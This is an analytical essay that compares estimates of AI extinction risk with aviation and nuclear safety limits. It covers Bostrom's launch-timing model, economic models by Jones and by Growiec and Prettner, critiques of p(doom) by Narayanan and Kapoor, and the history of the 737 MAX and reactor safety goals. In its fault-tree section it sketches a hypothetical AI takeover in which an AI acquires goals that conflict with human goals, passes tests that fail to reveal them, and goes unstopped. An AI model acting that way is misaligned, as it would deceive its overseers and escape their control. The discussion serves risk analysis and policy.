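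This surprised readers who knew Bostrom's earlier work, much of which is about the enormous number of people who could live in the future. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the article's statement that it adopts this view a "deniability clause". He says it allows Bostrom to argue for haste and then disown the recommendation as the mere result of an assumption. He thinks Bostrom should take responsibility for analysing this perspective first and leaving future generations for a later article, which might come too late.

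Bostrom replies that a plausible moral theory may have several parts, and that working out what each implies is ordinary philosophy. He notes that his earlier articles did this for the opposite view. He also argues that governments are closer to serving their existing citizens than to weighing the interests of everyone who might ever live. But, as critics responded, caring less about future people is different from not caring whether there are any. Many people alive now want humanity to continue after them.

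Even a little concern for later generations can considerably delay the best launch date in the model. If a 50% risk falls by 10% a year and there is no discounting, launching at the best time for existing people gives them an average of about 910 more years. If they would give up a tenth of that for later generations, they could wait nearly 20 years instead of nine, and the risk at launch would be about 6% instead of 19%.

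One critic proposed a different bargain, in which superintelligence is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the other 3% another 1,400 years of life. In the simple model, this has the same value as a 97% chance of killing everyone, yet most people would find it monstrous. The critic's bargain is also better for humanity's future, since the survivors could have descendants. Bostrom answered that deliberately killing people by lottery may be wrong in a way that allowing technology to advance is not, even if the expected consequences are equal. He added that the lottery would leave people with extremely unequal lives. His answer gives a reason to reject the lottery, but the calculation still leaves out future generations.

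### Who gains, and how much they want it

Averages also don't show how interests conflict among people alive today. If AI added 20 years to everyone's life, someone with five years left would gain from a launch at any risk below 80%, while someone with 70 years left would gain only if the risk were below 22%. Bostrom accepts that the old, the sick and the poor have more reason to want an early launch than the young and comfortable. He adds that a policy giving extra weight to the worst off would therefore favour moving faster.

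That conclusion depends on what counts as being badly off. Some people think that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life and gains little from more years. On this view, the young have the stronger claim because a failed launch could deprive them of the 70 years that older people have already had. The best launch date would then be much later. Bostrom thinks this view is mistaken because old age seems less worth extending mainly due to the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

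The model also assumes that everyone would get the treatment. If only one person in ten did, average life expectancy would still rise at any risk up to 77%, but the other nine would bear the risk without gaining any years.

According to Häggström, the calculation also misrepresents what people want. He expects that most ordinary people would reject even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000. He also objects that the article never mentions consent.

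Bostrom allows for caution in some versions of the model. He notes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, so extra years must lose some of their value as they accumulate. He represents this with a risk-aversion parameter of 0.26, taken from health economics research. In the simple model, where everyone lives exactly 40 or 1,400 years, this lowers the threshold only from 97% to about 93%. Someone with this degree of caution would refuse the coin flip but accept the same bet if the chance of death were a little under 40%. Häggström has far more cautious people in mind, and surveys could help settle which description is more accurate.

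### Longer lives without superintelligence

Some critics reject the choice between superintelligence and death in 40 years, because narrower AI or ordinary medical research might slow ageing without the same danger. Bostrom acknowledges that it might make sense to wait 50 years for safer AI if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years. His critics complain that he treats this possibility as a side case and never estimates how likely it is.

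Even a modest medical advance would lower the acceptable risk. With no discounting and safety work that cuts the risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch in the model is when the risk is 19%. If medicine doubled remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 80, the best time would be when the risk had fallen to 10%. Anyone who expects such progress should therefore demand a safer launch, even if they care only about people alive today.

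### What economic growth can justify

*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2023 paper by the Stanford economist Chad Jones, models a society that must decide how long to keep using AI. Using it makes consumption per person grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction each year. Jones says he made up the risk figure for illustration.

Whether the benefits justify the risk depends on how the value of life changes as people get richer. Economists estimate, from the sums that Americans accept for small risks of death, that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. Using the AI for another year brings a 10% gain in consumption and a 1% risk of losing everything. Continuing is therefore worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

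With logarithmic utility, where each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, the value of life rises slowly. It takes 40 years to reach ten years' consumption, by which time people are 55 times richer and have taken a one in three chance of extinction. Jones then raises the risk-aversion parameter from 1, its value for logarithmic utility, to 2, so that extra consumption loses its value faster. In that case, society stops after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of 4%. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, society should never start, even with logarithmic utility.

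In a second model, extinction is a one-time risk at the moment of launch. The table gives the highest risk worth taking under several assumptions about what a successful launch would bring.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

Infinite wealth adds so little in the lower rows because the parameter there is above 1, which means that well-being approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. Americans today are already fairly close to that ceiling, so even unlimited wealth would add far less to their well-being than extinction would take away.

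This ceiling doesn't apply to longer life, because an extra year is worth having even when people already have everything they could buy. Jones describes lower mortality as "in the same units" as extinction risk. If AI also halves the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, the tolerable risk at a risk aversion of 2 rises from 4.9% to 29%. Most of this comes from the longer lives, since halving the death rate would justify a 25% risk even if consumption never changed.

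Giving future generations more weight can lower or raise the tolerable risk in this model. If AI brings infinite consumption but does not lengthen lives, the tolerable risk at a risk aversion of 2 falls from 7.1% to 3.1% when the future counts almost as much as the present. If AI also halves the death rate, the tolerable risk rises from about 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. But Jones assumes that the death rate would otherwise stay at 1% forever. If medicine would halve the death rate a century later without AI, AI would only bring that improvement forward, while extinction would prevent it permanently.

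Jones also leaves out the option of waiting for safer AI and the possibility that people dislike a shared risk of extinction more than the same risk spread over separate individuals. In *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, Houlden (2024) added pauses for safety work to Jones's model. An August 2025 correction to the code showed that pausing is the best choice for some parameter values.

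### Why Growiec and Prettner tolerate so little

Growiec and Prettner reach much stricter results with a similar method. They imagine a planner who wants the best for humanity and measures well-being with the function

*u*(*C*) = (*C*^(1−θ) − 1) / (1 − θ)

where *C* is consumption as a multiple of the minimum needed to survive and θ is the risk-aversion parameter. When θ is 1, the function becomes the logarithm of *C*. When θ is 2, utility can never exceed 1. Raising consumption from one to two times subsistence adds 0.5, the next doubling adds 0.25, and each further doubling adds half as much as the one before.

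The planner compares a world without an AI takeover, where consumption grows by 1.75% a year, with a gamble on a takeover. If the AI has the right goals, growth accelerates to 30% a year. If it has the wrong goals, which happens with probability *p*, everyone dies immediately. Let *W*₀ be total discounted well-being without a takeover, and *W*ₐ the total after a takeover by an AI with the right goals. The planner is indifferent when (1 − *p*) × *W*ₐ = *W*₀, so the highest tolerable risk is *p* = 1 − *W*₀/*W*ₐ.

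At a discount rate of 3%, this gives about 45% for θ = 1, 0.28% for θ = 1.5 and 0.001% for θ = 2. (One passage in the article prints the middle result as 0.0028%, but its table gives a probability of 0.0028, or 0.28%.) Growiec and Prettner consider θ = 1.5 realistic and therefore conclude that a planner should avoid such AI unless it is almost completely safe.

Bounded utility explains part of the fall from 45% to 0.001%, but a larger part comes from an assumption, implied by the results, that people today consume about 47,000 times the subsistence minimum. That would put them at 99.5% of the maximum possible well-being when θ is 1.5 and 99.998% when θ is 2, leaving so little to gain that hardly any risk is worth taking. The same assumption makes a year of life implausibly valuable. The next table shows its implied value, and how the tolerable risk changes if a year of life is worth six years'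 consumption, as in Jones's model, with the growth and discount rates unchanged.

| θ | Tolerable risk in Growiec and Prettner | Implied value of a year of life, in years' consumption | Tolerable risk if that value is six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

Few people behave as if a year of life were worth 430 years of consumption, let alone 47,000, so the last column is more believable. The acceptable risk still falls sharply as θ rises, but it stays well above any industrial limit.

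With θ at 1, the planner would accept a 10% risk of immediate extinction if there were no way to reduce it, but Growiec and Prettner calculate that the same planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove that risk. They find that society spends far too little on making AI safe, even on assumptions that favour building it.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has suggested that about 2% is the highest risk worth accepting. This is close to Jones's result for growth alone at a risk aversion of 3. In the life-expectancy model, a 2% risk would break even if AI added about ten months to the average life. Spread over ten years, that risk would be 0.2% a year, 20 times the limit of one in 10,000.

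### How industrial limits treat benefits

Some safety rules already take benefits into account. Doctors give highly toxic drugs to patients who would otherwise die, and NASA accepts a far higher risk for astronauts than any airline could for its passengers. Britain's definition of a tolerable risk also refers to benefits. The duty to keep reducing such a risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP) ends only when further reductions would cost grossly more than they are worth. The planner who would tolerate a 10% risk but give up a lot to remove it follows a similar principle.

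In the British system, however, benefits normally matter only when the risk is below a ceiling. A factory can't expose its neighbours to a yearly risk of death of one in 1,000 just because its products are unusually valuable. Aircraft certification takes even less account of a flight's benefits, since the limit of one in a billion per hour is the same whether a plane carries tourists or a transplant surgeon.

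These ceilings make sense for industries whose benefits to each exposed person are modest. For someone with 40 years left, a constant extra risk of one in 10,000 a year takes about two months off life expectancy. A power station could plausibly make up for that with cheap electricity and jobs. A one-off 10% risk of extinction takes four years off life expectancy, which no power station could make up for. AI might if it cured most diseases, so its defenders can fairly argue that regulators did not design their ceilings for a technology with such large benefits.

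But wealth alone can justify a risk of tens of percent only if its value keeps growing without much of a limit. Otherwise, most of the benefit has to come from longer lives, and most of the people who bear the risk have to receive that benefit. People who value the survival of humanity for its own sake will usually accept less risk. Whether anyone may make such a choice for others is a separate question.

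It must also be impossible to get the benefits more safely, including by building the same technology later. In the life-expectancy model without discounting, waiting is justified at a 10% risk only if safety work can reduce the risk by about 20% a year or more. At a 25% risk, about 7% a year is enough. Greenblatt's estimates suggest such progress may be possible. If the risk of takeover fell by the same proportion each year, from 75% under his weakest plan to 7% over the ten years of his strongest, it would fall by about 21% a year. The comparison is rough, since Greenblatt estimates takeover rather than extinction and his plans differ in effort as well as time. Even so, with these numbers the best wait before launching under Bostrom's formula is almost nine years.

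## The view that the figures cannot be compared

Russell's ratios and Bostrom's launch dates both start from an estimate of AI risk, such as 10% or 25%. Some critics think nobody knows enough to make such an estimate, so dividing it by an aviation limit or putting it into a formula is pointless. An engineer can show how a reactor's risk figure was calculated so that others can check it, but researchers don't agree on how an AI takeover would happen.

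### How engineers calculate a reactor's risk

The engineers use probabilistic risk assessment. They list the events that could start an accident, work out what else would have to go wrong for each one to cause serious harm, and estimate how likely each failure is. They often draw part of this reasoning as a fault tree, a diagram with a serious failure at the top and the combinations of smaller failures that could cause it underneath. If several independent failures must all happen, they multiply the probabilities. If any one failure would be enough, they add them, which is accurate as long as the probabilities are small.

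In a simplified example with invented numbers, a reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water over its fuel. If the grid connection fails, either of two diesel generators can run the pumps. Each generator fails to start 2% of the time, so if the failures were unrelated, both would fail 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04% of the time. But a flood or a contaminated fuel supply could disable both at once. If the chance of that is 0.1%, the chance of having no generator rises to about 0.14%. An assessor who overlooked these shared causes would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 3.5.

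The engineers then follow the accident forward from the loss of the grid. Suppose this happens once in 20 years, and that if the generators also fail, the crew has a one in ten chance of not restoring power before the fuel overheats. The yearly chance of severe fuel damage by this route is

0.05 × 0.0014 × 0.1 = 0.000007

or seven in a million. A full assessment adds up many such routes to get the core damage frequency, which is the estimated yearly chance of severe fuel damage. Regulators can compare that with the benchmark of one in 10,000.

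Some inputs are easy to measure because grid failures and generator tests happen often enough to count. The crew's chance of failure is partly a judgment. Assessments of this kind have missed real accidents, but a critic who thinks one entry is wrong can change it and recalculate the total.

### Applying the method to a takeover

One can draw a similar tree for an AI takeover. Suppose five things have to happen: developers build AI that far surpasses people, it acquires goals that conflict with human goals, tests fail to reveal this, it gets enough access to act, and nobody stops it. If each step has a 50% chance given the steps before it, the risk is about 3%. At 80% per step it is 33%, and at 20% it is 0.03%. Informed people could defend any of these values, so the tree shows which steps they disagree about but not who is right.

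A similar calculation in Bates's *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* gave a best estimate of about 1.6% for the risk of a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI. The inputs were uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so Bates preferred the looser conclusion that the true risk is more likely than not under 3%.

Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain why such inputs are hard to find. Engineers design a generator part by part and know what each part does. AI developers adjust billions or trillions of numbers until a system performs well, so they have no complete blueprint of how it works. The system may also behave differently outside the laboratory. Companies mostly measure capabilities, such as how well a model can carry out a cyberattack. A risk calculation needs more than these scores, because the harm also depends on who uses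 the model, against what target and by what route.

Defenders of takeover estimates reply that decisions about new hazards have always relied on expert judgment. This is largely true, and Touzet and colleagues include structured questioning of experts among the standard tools of risk assessment. In a reactor assessment, however, engineers usually agree on the structure of the risk tree and use judgment to fill in only some of its entries, whereas a takeover estimate depends on judgment for the structure and nearly all the entries. So expert judgment about AI is legitimate evidence, but a p(doom) doesn't deserve the same confidence as a core damage frequency.

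### Why Narayanan and Kapoor would keep p(doom) out of policy

Two Princeton computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), make the most detailed criticism of these estimates in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They accept researchers forecasting extinction but object to governments acting on the forecasts. They argue that a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and that it cannot do so by citing a forecaster's unexplained estimate of 10%.

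One way to justify a probability is to count similar past cases, as an insurer does with drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor think no past event is similar enough to losing control of superintelligence, including the extinction of animal species and the industrial revolution. Another is to use a well-tested theory. This works for asteroids because people have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the rare large ones. No comparable theory connects progress in AI to a takeover. That leaves subjective probabilities, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

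Extrapolating from the deaths that AI has already caused would not help either. The blogger titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that there are too few such deaths to establish a trend. Any figure they did yield would probably be tiny, but it would describe existing AI, not the future systems that people worry about.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay explained why it is hard to separate a p(doom) from assumptions about safety work. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact without considering what governments might do to prevent it. But AI poses no risk unless people build it, and companies work on controlling their systems as part of making a good product.

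Even within the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the forecasts varied widely. The middle half of the AI experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 between 0.25% and 12%. The lowest quarter of superforecasters gave answers too close to zero to see on the published graph. Participants spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superforecasters' records on questions such as elections reveal much about their skill at forecasting extinction. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an answer below 1% and so would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Yet under a standard scoring rule, it would take around a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the other forecaster would score better.

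This number is so high partly because the two forecasters in the example answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, roughly 100,000 would be enough. The error would show up much sooner in a set made up entirely of very rare events. If 300 independent events each had a 1% chance, there would be a 95% chance that at least one would happen. Someone who gave 1% to each of 300 one-in-a-million events would therefore soon look wrong, because probably none would happen. The main obstacle is that nobody can find 300 events comparable to an AI takeover and wait to see how many happen.

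Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that most estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One common scoring rule also gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who gives a 0% chance to something that then happens, which makes it safer to guess high. They acknowledge reasons why estimates might be too low, but find these less persuasive and leave them aside because they think the burden of proof lies with people who want restrictions.

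That may be a fair rule for policy debates, but it is not evidence that the estimates are too high overall. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is also a forecast about an unprecedented event, so their doubts about other forecasts apply to it.

Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024) that probabilities can be useful for policy because they make forecasters accountable by letting other people check who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that forecasts of milestones, such as AI's effects on jobs, can be valuable. A good record on milestones is some reason to trust a forecaster on the early steps towards a takeover, such as when AI will surpass people, but a weaker reason to trust them on whether anyone could then stop it.

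Their later work takes the same general position. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give no probabilities and make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the institute, they argue that restrictions need a stronger justification when the harm is only anticipated. They would rather invest in resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Resilience makes sense against cyberattacks, but it is a weak answer to a takeover, which is permanent by definition. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also disputes their treatment of "speculative" risks as a separate, low-priority category.

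Their most recent statement is *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. They plan to test this regularly, and in their first results, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that AI agents had written. Such tests can't produce a p(doom), but they can replace guesses about one of the steps with evidence.

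### Whether low estimates still exceed the limits

Another reply to the critics is that precision hardly matters, because even the low estimates exceed industrial limits. The table tests this claim with forecasts of extinction caused by AI from the 2022 tournament, as reported by Narayanan and Kapoor. It spreads each forecast evenly over the 78 years to 2100.

| Forecast | Total by 2100 | Against 1 in 10,000 a year | Against 1 in a million | Against 1 in 100 million |
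|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, upper quartile | 12% | 16 times the limit | 1,600 times | 160,000 times |
| AI experts, median | 3% | 4 times | 390 times | 39,000 times |
| AI experts, lower quartile | 0.25% | a third of the limit | 32 times | 3,200 times |
| Superforecasters, upper quartile | 1% | 1.3 times | 130 times | 13,000 times |
| Superforecasters, median | 0.38% | half the limit | 49 times | 4,900 times |

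The reply is right about the two stricter limits, because every forecast in the table is at least 30 times higher than either one. It is wrong about the loosest limit, which the median superforecaster's estimate meets, and about the superforecasters who answered close to zero. Narayanan and Kapoor think even the superforecasters' figures may be vast overestimates.

But doubting the estimates is not enough to bring the risk under a limit. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that the experts' median of 3% is right and a 90% chance that the risk is zero. Their overall estimate is 0.3%, or nearly 40 in a million a year. To get down to one in a million a year, they would have to be more than 99.7% sure that the risk is zero. Narayanan and Kapoor could object that the 10% is as arbitrary as any p(doom), but then nobody would have grounds to say that AI meets the limit.

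They have also indicated roughly what they would consider a low figure. When Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described her p(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic, they wrote that it was about a thousand times too high for that label. An optimist's figure would then be around 0.015%. Spread over 78 years, that is about two in a million a year, still slightly above the level British regulators treat as broadly acceptable.

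### Opposite lessons from the same gap

LeCun takes the lack of evidence as a reason not to worry. According to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), he thinks predictions of extinction are wrong and "extremely destructive", partly because they are making some teenagers depressed. In TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*, he argued against the alarm by saying that nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet and put a thousand people on it without testing it. He said that airliners became safe through decades of careful engineering, which few people could follow in detail, whereas almost anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to fail.

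LeCun is right that a long list of imaginable failures is poor evidence that engineers won't prevent them. But his comparison assumes that AI companies will test their systems as thoroughly as aircraft makers do. Aviation also became safer partly because investigators could study each crash and manufacturers could then improve their planes, which would not be possible after an AI takeover. His own estimate, under 0.01%, is as much a personal judgment as the higher estimates are.

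In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West also regard extinction scenarios as speculative. They work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. LeCun sees no verified danger and wants development to continue, but Khlaaf and Myers West think AI systems haven't been shown to be safe. They want the military and other critical users to reject systems that can't meet established limits.

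Khlaaf and Myers West follow Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and helped found risk analysis. Starr thought that experts in a democracy should measure a risk and let the public's representatives decide how much of it to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West accuse AI developers of making that decision themselves, and of using an arms race with China and the threat of extinction as excuses for lower standards.

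Khlaaf and Myers West also accuse developers of "safety revisionism", borrowing engineers' terms while dropping the verification behind them. A safety case, for example, is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Regulators often base approvals on one. A safety case has to show that the system meets an existing limit, but Khlaaf and Myers West say Google DeepMind uses safety cases to set its targets. They also criticise companies for promising that their models won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" without defining the term or attaching a number to it.

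Engineers use an industrial scale called the safety integrity level to grade protective systems by how often they fail when needed. Systems at the lowest level fail between 1% and 10% of the time, and those at the highest fail between 0.001% and 0.01% of the time. Each grade applies to a defined job. Similarly, aviation regulators certify a particular aircraft design, not vehicles in general. Khlaaf and Myers West therefore argue that high scores on general tests can't establish that a model is fit to help choose military targets.

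Their criticism is most convincing for uses like this, where an engineer can say exactly what a failure would be. It is harder to apply to a takeover, because a regulator could approve a model for each of a hundred jobs and still miss a danger that arises from the model itself.

Russell's demand for proof of safety doesn't depend on p(doom) being reliable. Regulators refuse a reactor a licence when its operator can't produce a sound figure for its risk. Khlaaf and Myers West's account of safety cases supports the same treatment for any system that requires approval. But regulators could treat AI this way only if a law made developers ask for approval. Russell wants such a law, while Narayanan and Kapoor think the people who want restrictions should have to justify them. Better estimates alone would not resolve that disagreement. The lack of a sound figure may be a good reason to withhold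 approval, but it can't support Russell's claim that AI is up to a million times too dangerous, because it doesn't show how large the risk is.

### Using risk limits without relying on them alone

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes a role for risk limits that allows for poor estimates. AI companies already use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they promise extra safeguards. A company might set one where a model could give useful instructions for making a biological weapon. The company can test for that ability more reliably than it can estimate how many people the model might kill. But a capability threshold includes no probability of harm, so nobody knows whether it keeps the risk acceptably low.

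They suggest starting with a risk limit, such as the largest increase in the chance of a biological attack that society would accept from one model. Researchers would then map how the model's abilities could lead to deaths, and work out how capable it could become before the risk exceeded the limit. That point would become the capability threshold. The risk limit should inform the choice of threshold but not determine it, at least until estimates improve. A company that exceeded the risk limit might have to notify its board or a regulator, or carry out further tests.

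A limit set in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But it also encourages the company to produce a low estimate. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check these estimates, or that companies ask separate assessors about each stage of an attack, such as planning it, acquiring the materials and releasing the weapon.

Whoever sets a limit must also specify what it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three hazards (debris, toxic gas and blast). They now allow 100 in a million from all three together, which is nearly the same total. Similarly, a limit on takeover alone should be stricter than a limit on every kind of AI disaster. Also, if companies count only the risk they add to what their competitors are already creating, each could behave recklessly and use the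 others' behavior as an excuse.

This approach works better for biological weapons than for an AI takeover. Experts can list the stages of a biological attack and find evidence about some of them. For a takeover, the least certain part is how a model's abilities would lead to the harm, so any capability threshold calculated from it would be just as uncertain.

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research group SaferAI, want developers to fill this gap by mapping each route from a hazard to the final harm and estimating its probability and severity. Independent experts would audit the results, and regulators would compare them with a limit before allowing a model's release. Most existing studies either describe scenarios without estimating their probability or produce numbers without a full scenario. The researchers also found that nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance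 and submarines all combine probabilities with firm guarantees against outcomes they consider unacceptable. Developers can't yet give strong guarantees about systems they don't fully understand, so Touzet and colleagues call for research into AI that can be proved safe.

In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) reviewed every stage of risk management, from setting limits to reducing risk. They found no stable scientific consensus, and they agree with Khlaaf and Myers West that some AI safety practices conflict with established risk management or may undermine it. Some of the problems they list need new science, but others remain only because companies haven't adopted methods that risk specialists already agree on. For example, most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems, although they could do this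 without estimating any probabilities.

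## How aviation and nuclear power set their limits, and whether they meet them

Regulators based the aviation and nuclear limits on accident records, rough assumptions and compromise. The limits apply to calculations about a design, and some of those calculations have turned out to be badly wrong. People who compare AI with hazardous industries often mistake a limit such as one in a billion for a measurement of how safe planes are.

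### Where one in a billion comes from

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requires makers of large airliners to show that every catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable". A failure condition is a dangerous state of the aircraft, such as the loss of all its flight controls, whatever faults cause it. It is catastrophic if it would kill several people, usually with the loss of the plane. Engineers can call it extremely improbable if they don't expect it to occur even once in the working lives of all planes of that type. When they can calculate a probability, the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) provides a scale that sets lower limits for more severe failures. European regulators use matching terms.

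| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually the loss of the plane | About 1 in a billion |

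The last figure dates from the certification of Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours. They estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them, and decided that a new plane's systems should do no worse than that, which gave all the systems together an allowance of one in 10 million. Adding up every hazard on the plane to check this total proved impractical. So the regulators assumed that a plane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

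1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The FAA adopted the figure in 1982 and has kept it because planes designed to meet it have had an acceptable safety record. None of the three inputs was precise, and the hundred was an assumption chosen for convenience.

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition, not to a whole flight. Suppose airlines fly 5,000 planes of one type for 60,000 hours each, or 300 million hours in all. A failure condition exactly at the limit would occur 0.3 times on average, so it would probably never happen. A hundred such conditions would together cause about 30 crashes. Successful airliners have had far fewer such crashes, so most of their failure conditions must be much less likely than the limit allows.

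The calculation also leaves out most causes of accidents, including pilot error. Separate rules cover the plane's structure and bursting engines. The FAA states that its values "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations".

A low calculated probability is also not enough for approval. Designers have to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is, and show that this would not be catastrophic. They can't use a calculation of one in a billion to dismiss a failure that experience shows can happen. But the FAA may accept a result up to three times the limit, because calculations of such small probabilities are uncertain.

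Crashes are much more common than one in a billion flight hours. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in about 40.6 million flights in 2024. If the average flight lasts a little over two hours, that is about one fatal accident per 12 million flight hours. This rate is roughly 80 times the limit for one failure condition, but less than a tenth of the rate that the British regulators started from.

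Hubinger's estimate is about 1,200 times the aircraft limit, but that limit covers one failure condition, while his estimate covers every way that AI might kill everyone. Crashes from all causes are a fairer comparison. Per hour, his estimate is about 15 times the 2024 rate of fatal accidents and close to the rate from the 1960s. The gap is still large. At the 2024 rate, a person who spent ten years continuously aboard airliners would have less than a 1% chance of being in a fatal accident.

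### The 737 MAX

Boeing's 737 MAX passed certification, but two of the planes then crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, one faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so software called MCAS repeatedly pushed it down.

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure condition because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and correct it within seconds. The rules let a single fault cause a major failure. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, it could not have relied on one sensor.

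The airlines had fewer than 400 of these planes, and none had flown for two years, so the fleet can't have logged much more than 2.5 million hours. Two crashes in that time is a rate about 800 times the limit for a catastrophic failure condition. Yet the sensor failures were rare enough to meet the limit for a major failure condition. Boeing misjudged what would happen after the sensor failed, and even a perfect measurement of the sensor's reliability would not have corrected that error.

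After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing didn't fix the software. It let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. Congress tightened the certification law in 2020. The changes required the FAA to make manufacturers document more clearly both failures and the time pilots need to respond to them, and the FAA's 2024 guidance follows that requirement.

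AI developers face a similar problem when they assess how much harm a model could do. The harm depends partly on how quickly people would notice the model misbehaving and whether they could still stop it. A company that is too optimistic about this may put a dangerous failure in a mild category, where much weaker safeguards look sufficient.

### The Reactor Safety Study

Nuclear regulators began without a numerical limit. In the 1950s, the US Atomic Energy Commission made pessimistic assumptions about hypothetical accidents and required several layers of protection against them. It did not calculate the remaining risk. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), no method for doing so existed until the Reactor Safety Study of 1975.

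Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study. His team used fault trees and similar diagrams to trace how accidents could develop at two American reactors, and put the chance of a core meltdown at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The study's summary suggested that 100 reactors were about as likely as a meteorite to kill 1,000 or more people, with a chance of roughly one in a million a year. This comparison counted only deaths soon after an accident, not deaths from cancer years later.

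The comparison was popular with supporters of nuclear power, but critics attacked both the summary and the calculations behind it. The NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the study. In 1978 the group praised the method but found that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates. The group could not tell whether the estimates were too high or too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down.

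The Three Mile Island accident improved the reputation of Rasmussen's method, because his team had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as important dangers, and both contributed to the accident. The study was therefore more useful for finding weak points in a reactor than for telling the public how safe it was. An AI risk model might likewise show which safeguards matter most, even if nobody could trust its estimate of the total risk.

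### How regulators chose their nuclear goals

Chauncey Starr had already proposed a range for the risk from nuclear power. As Khlaaf and Myers West recount, his upper bound was one death per 10,000 people a year, about the risk people accept in everyday life. His design target was about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards.

After Three Mile Island, the NRC's independent committee of reactor experts drafted its own safety goals. For each kind of risk, it proposed a limit for all plants and a lower target. It based some of these levels on the alternatives to nuclear power. Pollution from a coal plant would kill an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity. The committee proposed rejecting reactors that would cause more than ten delayed cancer deaths for the same output, with a goal of fewer than two.

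The NRC began a trial of its first safety goals in 1983 and adopted a final version in 1986. Under the final version, nuclear plants should add no significant risk to the life and health of people nearby, and their risk to society should be comparable to or lower than that of other practical ways to generate electricity. A similar rule for AI would compare its risk with that of other ways to cure diseases or raise incomes. Bostrom's critics think he neglects these alternatives.

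To make "no significant risk" measurable, the NRC set two numerical objectives:

- An average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from reactor accidents no higher than 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents.
- People living within ten miles should face a risk of fatal cancer from the plant no higher than 0.1% of the risk from all other causes of cancer.

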